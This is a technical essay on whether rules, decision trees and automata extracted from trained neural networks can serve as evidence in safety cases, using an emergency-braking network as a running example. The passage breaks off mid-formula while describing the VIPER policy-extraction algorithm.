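# Extracted rules and surrogate models as evidence in safety arguments

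## Safety arguments and simplified models of a network

A neural network computes its output from its input using a large number of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. No engineer writes down the resulting behaviour, and people can seldom tell from the weights what the network will do with a given input. They therefore often build a simpler model from the trained network and read that instead. The simpler model may be a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, a machine with a few states or, for language models, a sparser replacement for some of the internal layers. This practice is decades old. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations of AI systems, lists papers from 1995 onwards that compare the simpler model's outputs with those of the original network.

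Engineers who must show that a system is safe could use a readable copy of its network as evidence. If the copy never does anything dangerous, perhaps the network never does either. Whether this inference is justified depends on how safety arguments work and on what the copy has in common with the network.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them in aviation, rail, nuclear power and several other industries. The broader term "assurance case" also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) lists the parts of an assurance case: claims about properties of the system, a body of evidence, arguments that link the evidence and any assumptions to the claims,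 and a justification for the choice of top-level claim and the method of reasoning.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical fragment of a safety case for a highly capable general-purpose AI model. The claim is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the model offline. Three narrower claims support it, about incident monitoring, revision of the safety case and the emergency shutdown protocol. Even if all three are true, delays could occur between these activities, so the fragment includes a side-claim that they follow each other without delay. The evidence for the claim about the shutdown protocol is a successful test, accompanied by another side-claim that the test resembled real conditions. The fragment also includes a doubt, which is that staff may not follow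 the protocol under pressure.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt that evidence supports its claim. Barrett and colleagues describe three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, even if the evidence is good. Evidence from simplified models is especially open to undercutting. Anyone can read a short rule, so a finding about it can be beyond dispute and still have no bearing on the network.

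*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), which summarizes the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, separates what the evidence is from what it means. A "measured claim" might be that tests met a demanding standard of code coverage and found no faults. The "useful claim" above it might be that the program contains no unreachable code. The step between them is a substitution, which replaces the claim people care about with a similar one they can assess more directly. A substitution needs a warrant, a side-claim that justifies it. Bloomfield and Rushby want the lower claim and the side-claim together to entail the upper claim. If the two claims only suggest the upper one, the author should flag the step as inductive and treat it with special care.

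Each additional step in a safety argument reduces confidence in its conclusion. For an argument fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the overall claim required 99.3% confidence in every component. Bloomfield and Rushby rate numerical methods of this kind as fairly weak, but the direction of the effect is not in doubt. An argument that relies on a simplified model has at least one more component than an argument about the network itself.

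### Why neural networks fit badly

With conventional software, a safety engineer can read both the code and a specification of what the program should do, and compare them. According to *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), this is a problem with machine learning because there is no clear specification, fixed in advance, against which to judge the learnt model, and humans cannot scrutinise the model itself.

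Even a diligent team could not supply the missing specification. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other firms, uses a pedestrian detector as an example. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" is closer to the intent, but the dictionary defines it as "human", which nobody can turn into a condition on pixels. In practice, the training data fill the gap. The paper concludes that the dataset is part of the specification and must meet the same standards of correctness and completeness as any other part, although a dataset can also introduce unintended behaviour.

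Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, reviewers inspect design and code to confirm that mechanisms for handling abnormal inputs are in place. A network usually has no line of code that implements such a mechanism, because its behaviour comes from data rather than instructions.

A rule in plain words is attractive as safety evidence because an engineer can compare it directly with a safety requirement. Delseny and colleagues agree that a precise and correct explanation would let a certifying authority assess a system with a proper understanding of its design, but they wrote in 2021 that concrete methods for showing an explanation to be correct were still lacking. They also repeat an observation from the earlier literature that a sufficiently complete causal model of a network could replace the network. Engineers who keep the network usually do so because the simpler model falls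 short of it in some respect.

### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

Suppose a network controls a vehicle's emergency brake. Its inputs are the distance to the object ahead and the closing speed, which is the rate at which that distance is shrinking. Its output is either "brake" or "do not brake". Engineers extract this rule from the trained network: "if distance is under 20 m and closing speed is above 5 m/s, brake".

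An extracted rule is a statement derived from a trained network, of the form "if the input satisfies A, the output satisfies B". It places no constraint on the output when the input doesn't satisfy A, so the braking rule doesn't cover an object 40 m away. A surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate all or part of a network and studied in its place. Adding "otherwise, do not brake" to the braking rule makes it a surrogate for the whole braking network, because it then gives an output for every input. Such a surrogate offers a global explanation. A local explanation covers only one input and its surroundings. An explanation of why the network braked at 18 m and 6 m/s, for example, may be correct near that input but badly wrong at 50 m.

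Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's outputs match the network's. Evaluators usually test it by running both on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. *Unifying VXAI* collects several variants. For a single rule, fidelity can mean precision, which is the share of inputs meeting the rule's condition for which the network gives the output the rule predicts. For a local surrogate, evaluators compare outputs only in a neighbourhood of the chosen input. For unbalanced data, they may score each class separately. This matters in the braking example because vehicles usually have nothing to brake for, so a useless surrogate that never brakes would match the network on nearly all of a driving log.

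Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the network's, whether or not those outputs are correct. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, compared surrogates with networks that predict a numerical quantity. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost the accuracy that had set the network apart from simpler models. In several cases, a high-fidelity surrogate predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. A surrogate can also get a perfect fidelity score by copying an unsafe network, such as one that brakes too late.

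Faithfulness is a stronger requirement that the surrogate reach its outputs in the same way as the network. (Usage varies, and *Unifying VXAI* calls the comparison of outputs "output faithfulness".) Suppose the braking network in effect computes the time to collision, distance divided by closing speed, and brakes whenever this is under four seconds. Every situation that the extracted rule covers meets that condition, so the rule has perfect precision, even though the network contains no 20 m threshold. An engineer who thought the network used the threshold would expect no braking at 30 m, but the vehicle would brake there for an object closing at 10 m/s, because the time to collision is three seconds.

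In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured a related gap in language models. They studied a different kind of surrogate, an open model that stands in for a closed one whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, but the same question applies. They asked eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. Then they deleted the text one sentence at a time and recorded how much this preference changed. For the typical pair of models, one model's preferences accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other's, while the effects of the deletions on one model accounted for 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. The deletion figure was the lower of the two for every pair.

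Some of that gap comes from how the score is built, because two models that both tend to be right will agree for that reason alone. For example, agreement on preferences between Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o was 66% over all questions, but only 42% and 35% once Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their correct answer. When both models answered correctly, the gap could reverse. Deleting sentences also tests only which inputs matter to a model, not how it processes them. Examining a model's internals doesn't necessarily reveal that either. Attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives to each part of the text, were very similar across the open models and predicted almost nothing about the effects of the deletions.

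### From the surrogate to the network

The inference that tempts a safety engineer has two premises:

- The surrogate has property P.
- The surrogate resembles the network.
- Therefore, the network has property P.

Let P be the property "brakes whenever an object is under 20 m away and closing at more than 5 m/s". Anyone can confirm that the braking surrogate has P by reading it. Suppose the surrogate also agrees with the network on almost every input in a long driving log. These two premises do not rule out disagreements in the hazard region, the set of inputs on which a wrong output could cause harm. For example, the training data might have contained very few objects closer than 3 m, and the network might not brake for them. Both premises would then be true, but the conclusion that the network has P would be false.

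A surrogate's errors can fall in hazardous situations for reasons other than chance. These situations are rare in most logs, so getting them right does little to improve the surrogate's fit to a log. A simpler model is also likely to smooth over the isolated oddities that a safety engineer would want to find.

The inference can also mislead in the other direction, when a surrogate has a fault that the network lacks. This error is much easier to catch, because the fault occurs at a particular input, say 15 m and 7 m/s, and engineers can run the network on that input to check. When a surrogate has no faults, they have no such input to check. Surrogates are therefore easier to defend as a way of looking for problems than as proof that there are none.

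In a safety case, this inference substitutes the surrogate for the network without a warrant. SCSC asks authors to justify any difference between the basis of the evidence and the context of the claim, and here the evidence concerns the surrogate while the claim concerns the network. All three types of defeater apply. A recorded case in which the network failed to brake at 12 m and 8 m/s would rebut the claim. Measuring agreement on the same inputs used to build the surrogate would undermine the evidence. Even if the comparison was sound and the score high, a log with hardly any close objects would undercut the inference. The warrant needed depends on P, and it differs considerably among the properties that safety engineers care about.

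### Average behaviour, behaviour everywhere and reasons

Some claims concern average behaviour, for example that the braking network gives the wrong output on no more than a stated share of inputs in normal use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) expresses such claims as the probability of misclassifying an input drawn at random from the operating distribution, the mix of inputs that the system will meet in use. This probability changes if the mix changes. Even a constant error rate per object can imply very different risks, as Delseny and colleagues show with a detector that fails on one obstacle in a thousand. It fails 0.06 times per hour in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, where it meets one an hour.

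Other claims cover every input in a stated region, such as the claim that the network outputs "brake" for all distances under 20 m and all closing speeds above 5 m/s. One counterexample refutes such a claim. Establishing it takes more than successful tests, because the region contains far more inputs than anyone can try, so some further argument must cover the untested ones. In research on image classifiers, the region is often a small ball around one input, and the claim is that the classifier gives every point in the ball the same label.

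Whether safety engineers need such absolute claims is disputed. Dong and colleagues think they usually do not. They argue that every real application tolerates some risk and almost no network is robust to all perturbations of all inputs, so it is enough to show that the probability of failure is below a required threshold. This is persuasive where failures are of similar severity and the operating distribution is well known. It is less persuasive for the brake, because dangerous inputs are a small fraction of all driving, and a network could fail on most of them and still have an excellent average. An engineer can partly meet this objection by averaging over the hazard region alone, but that requires knowing how often each kind of hazard occurs. A claim about the whole region does not need that information because, if true, it holds for any mix of inputs inside the region.

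Another kind of claim is about the network's reasons, for example that it brakes because the time to collision is short. People want such claims mostly for inputs that are out of distribution, meaning unlike those on which anyone built or tested the surrogate. An average describes only the mix of inputs it was calculated from, and a claim about a region does not cover inputs outside that region. An engineer who knew that the network used time to collision would have some basis for predicting its behaviour at speeds that no test had covered. The prediction could still be wrong, because a network can rely on time to collision nearly always and have an exception somewhere. So a true account of its reasons does not prove that it brakes on every input in the hazard region. Conversely, the braking rule can hold throughout that region and give the wrong reason.

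How useful a surrogate is depends on the claim it is meant to support. Engineers can usually estimate a network's average behaviour by running the network itself on a sample of inputs, so a surrogate adds little beyond convenience. Sampling cannot establish a claim about every input in a region, but an extracted rule at least provides a precise statement that someone can try to prove about the network. A readable surrogate could help most with claims about why the network produces its outputs, but a match between outputs is weaker evidence for these claims than for the other two kinds.

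## How rules and decision trees are extracted from trained networks

Extraction methods differ in how much of the network they use. Decompositional methods use the weights to derive rules for each unit inside the network, then chain these into rules from inputs to outputs. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They run it on many inputs, record the outputs and fit rules to the record. Eclectic methods examine the internal units but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, traces this division to a 1995 taxonomy. The first method appeared in 1988 and many more followed in the 1990s. Most of them suit networks with only a few layers.

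The choice of family affects which claims the rules could support. A pedagogical method does not use the network's internal computation, so its rules cannot show on their own why the network gives its outputs. Decompositional rules are better suited to showing this because they start from the network's arithmetic, but making them short enough to read usually means altering that arithmetic.

### Rules from weights

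A unit in a simple network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the unit's output is close to 1 ("on"), and otherwise it is close to 0 ("off"). When the inputs are also either on or off, we can calculate which combinations turn the unit on. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives the example of a unit with five inputs, weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a threshold of 9. If the first two inputs are on and the fifth is off, the total is at least 10, whatever the other two are. This gives the rule "if x1 and x2 and not x5, the unit is on", which is true of every input it covers. Two more rules complete the description: "if x1 and x2 and x3" and "if x1 and x3 and not x5".

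Searching for such rules becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, so *n* inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs. Early researchers therefore restricted the search. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) reports that Saito and Nakano, in 1988, allowed at most four conditions per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

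The method that Towell and Shavlik proposed instead, known as M-of-N, produces rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". These can be much more compact. The three rules for the unit above, for example, amount to one: x1 must be on, together with at least two of "x2", "x3" and "not x5". The method has six steps:

1. Group each unit's incoming weights by size.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
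3. Drop the groups that make no difference to whether the unit turns on.
4. Retrain the thresholds, keeping the weights fixed, to repair errors that the earlier steps introduced.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted sum of conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify this to an M-of-N rule without weights.

Their worked example is a unit with seven incoming weights. After the first two steps, four of the weights are 1.1 and three are 6.1. If the threshold is 11, two large weights are enough to turn the unit on, since they add up to 12.2, but one large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5. The small weights therefore never affect whether the unit turns on, so the method drops them and leaves the rule "if at least 2 of these 3 inputs are on, the unit is on". If the threshold were 10, one large weight and all four small ones would be enough, so dropping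 the small weights would change what the unit does on some inputs.

The algorithm also removes groups on weaker grounds. It runs the training examples through the network with each group switched off in turn, and removes any group whose absence never changes the state of its unit. A group that matters only in situations missing from the training data therefore disappears from the rules. If a braking network's training data contained no objects closer than 3 m, this step could remove the weights that determine how the network responds to an object at 2 m.

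The names in the rules come from the way Towell and Shavlik built their networks. They translated textbook rules about DNA into an initial network, with units for the concepts in those rules, and then trained it on examples. Each extracted rule is named after the concept its unit originally stood for, on the assumption that training has not changed the unit's meaning much. Meanings were usually stable in the networks they examined, but they cite earlier work suggesting that this may not always be true.

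One task was to recognise promoters, which are short DNA sequences that initiate gene expression. From a network of about 3,000 connections, the method extracted nine rules. They showed that the network had learned to disregard all the textbook rules about the twist of the DNA helix, which is the kind of discovery that makes extraction attractive.

On the training examples, the M-of-N rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% of the time for a second task, finding the boundaries of DNA segments that cells cut out when making proteins. When the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time. These last two figures rest on little data, because the networks made few errors on the examples they were trained on. Still, they suggest that the rules failed to reproduce most of the networks' mistakes, which are what a safety engineer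 most needs to find.

On new examples of the second task, the rules were more accurate than the network. Towell and Shavlik think this is because extraction removes quirks that the network picked up from its training data. This is useful if the rules will replace the network, but it is a defect in a surrogate, because the rules disagree with the network wherever they correct its errors.

The original method did not yield small, accurate rule sets for networks that lacked this built-in structure. Craven extended it to ordinary networks by changing the training so that weights would form clusters, and the resulting rules agreed with the promoter networks on 89.3% of test examples. The method still treats every unit as a meaningful concept, although networks often spread one concept over many units. The rule set may also grow with the size of the network, even if the network has learned something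 simple.

### Trees from queries

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik avoided both problems by ignoring the weights. Their mid-1990s algorithm, TREPAN, produces a decision tree, which classifies an input through a sequence of tests. Ordinary tree-learning algorithms run short of data as a tree grows, because each test divides the remaining examples among its branches. TREPAN can generate as many new inputs as it needs and label them by running the network.

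Applied to the braking network, TREPAN would first replace the labels in the driving log with the network's outputs. For the top of the tree, it would choose the test that best separates "brake" from "do not brake", such as "distance under 20 m". It would then try adding conditions to turn this into an M-of-N test. On the branch for short distances, it would generate new inputs with distances under 20 m, run the network on them and use the results to choose the next test. In the original experiments, the algorithm used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each test.

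A branch ends in a leaf, which assigns a class, when the network gives the same output for nearly all the inputs that reach it. Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of those inputs get the same output. If objects closer than 3 m make up 2% of the inputs at a leaf labelled "brake", the network could fail to brake for every one of them and the leaf would still meet this criterion.

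TREPAN also has a rule for deciding which part of the tree to refine next. It gives each node *n* the score

*f*(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the estimated share of those on which the tree matches the network. A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A node that receives 1% of inputs scores only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, even if it matches the network just half the time. The algorithm refines the common situation first and may reach its size limit, originally 15 tests, before it gets to the rare one. This is sensible if the aim is high average agreement, but the hazard region may well be the rare situation.

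The generated inputs also have weaknesses. TREPAN samples each feature's value according to its frequency in the training data, so values that are rare there are also rare among the generated inputs, unless the tests above a node require them. The original version also samples each feature independently, which can produce combinations that never occur in reality. When Craven later tested a refined version on six tasks, generated inputs clearly improved the trees' agreement with the networks on three. On a task of diagnosing faults in telephone lines, where many features depend on one another, agreement was considerably better without generated inputs.

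Craven and Shavlik tried the algorithm on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The extracted trees had between 9 and 12 tests on average and agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. They were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm, C4.5, learned directly from the data. For heart disease, the networks were right 84.5% of the time, the extracted trees 81.8% and the C4.5 trees 71.0%.

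TREPAN uses only a classifier's outputs, so it works with any kind of classifier, but the tests it selects for the tree, like the 20 m threshold in the braking rule, need not correspond to anything in the network. It also does not prove that any branch of the tree is true of the network. Proving this requires a separate method, such as validity interval analysis, which calculates limits on the values that units can take.

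### Logic programs from vision networks

A rule is readable only if its conditions are, so a rule can use medical measurements directly but not the pixels of an image. Neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with formal logic, take their conditions from inside the network instead. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2023) does this for convolutional networks, whose filters respond to particular patterns in an image. The method is a mixture in that it uses internal activations but learns its rules from examples. It isn't strictly eclectic, because its rules start from the filters and not from the network's inputs.

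NeSyFOLD begins with the last layer of filters. It turns each image into a list of true-or-false values, one per filter, where true means the filter responded strongly enough. This discards how strong each response was and where in the image it occurred. A response just below the cut-off is recorded as false, the same as no response at all, so a weak response to a pedestrian at dusk could be lost.

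A rule-learning algorithm then searches for a logic program that predicts the class of each image from its list. Such a program can contain exceptions, for example "the image shows a bathroom if filter 52 is true, unless filter 17 is true". The algorithm leaves out filters that the program does not need, even if they had some influence in the original network. The program replaces all the layers after the last layer of filters. An interpreter can run the program. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta write in a workshop paper on the system that the interpreter can also generate a justification for each prediction.

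At this stage the conditions are only numbered filters. To make the rules readable, someone has to work out what filter 52 responds to and replace the number with a word such as "bathtub". Researchers have done this by hand, but it is slow, so Padalkar and colleagues wrote an algorithm that assigns one or more concepts to each filter. People still have to supply the vocabulary, normally by marking and naming the objects in images.

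Naming a filter after one concept leaves out anything else it responds to. Sawant and Krejčí note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, that a single neuron often responds to a mixture of seemingly unrelated concepts. Suppose a filter labelled "pedestrian" responds to moving legs. The rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake" would look exactly like the safety requirement, but the filter would miss a person in a wheelchair. Checking the program's logic would not reveal this, because the fault is in the label.

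Vision transformers pose a further problem. They divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them through a mechanism called attention, so they lack separate components that each detect one concept. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) presents NeSyViT, a system that adds a layer to supply such components. The idea comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express activations in terms of a few active features at a time. Training pushes each neuron in the new layer to be either on or off and to respond to a high-level visual concept, and these neurons provide the conditions for the rules. The conditions may be cleaner than NeSyFOLD's, but the original transformer did not contain the layer that produces them, so the rules strictly describe a modified network.

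The logic program is a surrogate only if engineers deploy the original network, and then only for that network's later layers. If they deploy the hybrid, in which the program makes the final decision, the program is part of the system, so that step raises no question of fidelity. The filters that feed the program are still a neural network and need their own evidence.

### Evolved rule sets

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a pedagogical method that uses an evolutionary algorithm to find a short rule set that imitates a network. The algorithm recombines and randomly alters a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations, favouring those whose outputs match the network's on the most inputs. A typical condition compares a measurement with a threshold or with another measurement. When several rules apply to a patient, each adds its weight to the class it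 predicts, and the rule set outputs the class with the highest total. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

They tested it on medical data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, using small networks with two hidden layers. They trained each network only on patients whose measurements were in the middle of the range, and used patients with extreme measurements as an out-of-distribution test. The table gives averages over ten runs for the version that favours short rule sets, with the middle range defined as 80% of the data. Accuracy means agreement with the true diagnosis.

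| Data | Conditions in rule set | Network accuracy, middle range | Rule accuracy, middle range | Network accuracy, extremes | Rule accuracy, extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.5 | 100.0% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 92.5% |
| Heart disease | 7.0 | 88.8% | 89.3% | 77.7% | 84.8% |
| Diabetes | 5.8 | 74.9% | 72.4% | 69.2% | 69.8% |

Kodavanti and colleagues do not report how often the rules agreed with the network, but this can be partly inferred from their figures. In the middle range, the breast cancer network made no errors, so the rules disagreed with it exactly when they were wrong, and the two agreed on 94.7% of patients. At the extremes, the rules were right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network, so they must have disagreed with it on at least 16.6% of those patients.

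The paper's explanation is that short rules capture general principles, while networks also fit noise. If so, a hospital might do better to use the rules than the network. But the rules are misleading evidence about the network. Someone who judged the breast cancer network by its rules would expect it to be right for about 92% of extreme patients, when it was right for 76%.

In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues assumed that the original data were no longer available, so they generated random inputs within the range of each measurement and had the network label them. Rule sets evolved on these inputs, without the preference for brevity, were less accurate than those evolved on patient data. For breast cancer, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 92.7% in the middle range and from 90.9% to 86.7% at the extremes. They suggest this is probably because the network was inaccurate where it had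 little training data, and the rules now copied it there. They consider this a drawback, but it could help a safety engineer, who wants to know what the network does in those places.

### Size against agreement

A larger rule set or tree can follow a network more closely, but people find it harder to read. The original TREPAN paper and Craven's thesis give an idea of this tradeoff. Both cover the same four tasks, with networks of the same accuracy, but the paper limited trees to 15 tests and the thesis allowed up to 31. In the table, an M-of-N test counts as N conditions.

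| Task | Conditions, original | Agreement, original | Conditions, thesis | Agreement, thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 20.8 | 94.1% | 24.4 | 96.0% |
| Promoters | 23.8 | 85.7% | 105.5 | 89.1% |
| Protein coding | 36.0 | 92.4% | 70.5 | 94.1% |
| Congressional votes | 20.8 | 95.9% | 29.7 | 96.8% |

For promoters, the later version's trees had more than four times as many conditions as the earlier version's, and their agreement with the network was 3.4 percentage points higher. The later version also considered at least 10,000 inputs before choosing each test, ten times as many as the earlier one. The number of tests can be a poor guide to readability. The later promoter trees had only about 12 tests, but each test contained nine conditions on average.

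A larger tree does not always match the network better. Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark. A tree with a single test agreed with the network about 80% of the time, and adding another 30 tests did not significantly improve agreement. The network's predictions were mostly close to zero and often switched between small rises and small falls, which a tree could not easily reproduce.

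A rule set can sometimes be made smaller without reducing its agreement with the network. For promoters, Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N sets matched the network on 99% of training examples, while a direct search they ran for comparison produced a much larger set of 322 rules that matched it on 87%. The M-of-N form suited the problem better, perhaps because a promoter works when enough of several possible chemical bonds form. In NeuroRule, favouring short rule sets cut the breast cancer rules from 38.6 conditions to 1.5, while agreement in the middle range stayed at 94.7%. Padalkar and colleagues found that training a vision network to use fewer filters made the NeSyFOLD rules much more compact without reducing fidelity.

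An agreement score does not show where an extracted model and its network disagree, or how much those disagreements matter. Craven extracted a tree with only four tests from a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether each lift should stop or continue. The tree agreed with the network on 89% to 92% of decisions, depending on the pattern of traffic. Most of the disagreements occurred where the network estimated about the same value for both actions, so the choice made little difference. A braking network might also score braking and not braking about equally for an object 3 m away, if its training had included few such cases, but there the choice could decide whether the vehicle hits the object.

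## Extracting automata and control policies that can be checked by machine

A person can read a decision tree with 15 tests but will struggle to confirm that it gives a safe output for every input. A program can often confirm this, because decision trees and automata with a few states are simple enough for existing tools to cover every case. Some researchers therefore extract surrogates mainly so that a program can check them. A successful check proves that the surrogate's outputs are safe across a whole region of inputs, including inputs that nobody tried. The proof applies only to the surrogate, so engineers who keep the network also need some way to show that the result holds for the network.

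### Learning an automaton from a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates a list of numbers, called its state, and it accepts or rejects the sequence based on its final state. A finite automaton also accepts or rejects sequences, but it has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol. Standard algorithms can decide whether an automaton ever accepts a sequence that a specification forbids, even though there are infinitely many possible sequences.

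Suppose a recurrent braking network reads a series of radar readings, each either "near" or "far", and brakes if the last two were both "near". The L* algorithm, published by Dana Angluin in 1987, can recover this behaviour using two kinds of query. A membership query returns the correct output for one sequence, which here is found by running the network on it. An equivalence query takes a proposed automaton and either confirms that it matches the network on every sequence or returns a sequence on which the two differ, called a counterexample.

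L* keeps a table in which each row is a sequence, each column is a possible continuation, and each cell records the network's output for the two together. It treats sequences with identical rows as leading to the same state. In the example, it would work like this:

1. The only column at first is the empty continuation. The network does not brake after the empty sequence, "near" or "far", so all the rows are identical. L* proposes an automaton with one state, which never brakes.
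2. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "near, near".
3. L* adds a column for the continuation "near". The row for "near" now differs from the row for the empty sequence, because one more "near" makes the network brake. The row for "near, near" differs from both, because the network is already braking.
4. Adding one more reading to any of these sequences gives a row that is already in the table. L* proposes an automaton with three states, which is correct.

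If some finite automaton matches the network exactly and every query gets a correct answer, L* eventually finds the smallest such automaton. Equivalence queries are hard to answer correctly because nobody can compare a network with an automaton on infinitely many sequences.

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) answer these queries approximately by building a second automaton from the network's internal states. They divide the space of possible network states into regions, starting with just one, and treat each region as one state of this automaton. A program explores the two automata in parallel until it finds a sequence on which they disagree, then runs the network on that sequence to see which is wrong. If the L* automaton is wrong, the sequence becomes a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong,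 one of its regions contains network states that behave differently from each other, and the program splits that region.

Every counterexample found this way is genuine, because the program has checked it on the network. Agreement between the two automata is much weaker evidence because, as Weiss and colleagues acknowledge, both could still differ from the network. They trained networks on 54 randomly generated languages, and in 36 cases the procedure converged on exactly the language used in training. In one case it stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

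The method also found errors in networks with perfect accuracy on their training data. One network, trained to recognise balanced parentheses, classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly, but the extraction found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Another, trained to recognise simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction found that this network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". When Weiss and colleagues instead used random sampling to answer the equivalence queries for the email network, they found no new counterexamples in 400 seconds.

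The automaton extracted from the email network was useless as a surrogate. After three minutes it had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. The errors were still real, because the automaton was used only to choose which strings to try, and running the network on them had confirmed the errors.

### Replacing equivalence queries with random samples

Weiss and colleagues need access to the network's internal states. Angluin had already proposed an alternative that needs only its outputs. As *PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) explains, random sampling can replace equivalence queries if a statistical guarantee is acceptable. The program draws sequences at random from a fixed distribution and accepts the proposed automaton if it matches the network on all of them. For the *i*-th equivalence query, the number of sequences is

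*n*ᵢ = (1/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2),

where ε is the largest tolerable share of disagreements and δ is the largest tolerable chance of accepting an automaton that exceeds it.

If an automaton disagrees with the network on more than a share ε of sequences, the probability that *n* random sequences all miss the disagreements is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). Substituting the formula for *n*ᵢ gives a bound of δ/2ⁱ for the *i*th query. Over all the queries, the probabilities of a wrong acceptance add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ. The samples have to grow because each new proposal could let a bad automaton pass by luck. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the tenth query needs about 11,500 sequences.

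An automaton that passes is "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it disagrees with the network on at most a share ε of sequences. This guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the sample. For example, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, generate sequences one symbol at a time, with a fixed probability of stopping at each point. If that probability is 0.1, the average length is nine symbols and fewer than 3 sequences in 100,000 reach 100 symbols. An automaton could be wrong about every sequence that long and still meet a limit of ε = 0.001. The guarantee therefore covers only average behaviour, even though the automaton itself can be checked exhaustively.

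An extraction method can also leave out a whole class of inputs. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) examines an earlier method for languages with nested brackets. That method ran the network only on well-formed sequences and recorded all others as rejected without testing them. For a transformer trained on balanced brackets, it produced an automaton with two states. When da Silva and Yovine also ran the transformer on malformed sequences, the transformer accepted some of them, and the extracted automaton had 53 states.

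Their method works on transformers because it needs only yes-or-no outputs, but extracting automata from the networks now in use is difficult. Standard L* needs a limited set of symbols, whereas a real braking network would receive continuous measurements. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) presents an algorithm that handles very large or infinite sets of inputs and learns from recorded runs instead of queries. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows formally how to reduce transformers of the kind used in language models to automata with numerical weights, but also explains why nobody has been able to verify practical language models this way.

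### Decision trees that act as controllers

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that turns such a policy into a decision tree.

VIPER first runs the network, records the situations it meets and the actions it takes, and fits a decision tree to the record. This first tree is unreliable because its mistakes lead to situations that aren't in the record. VIPER therefore runs the tree in place of the network, records the situations it reaches, labels each with the action the network would have taken, and fits a new tree to the enlarged record. After repeating this many times (80 in one experiment), VIPER keeps the best tree.

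The examples do not all count equally. VIPER samples each situation *s* in proportion to

*V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*),

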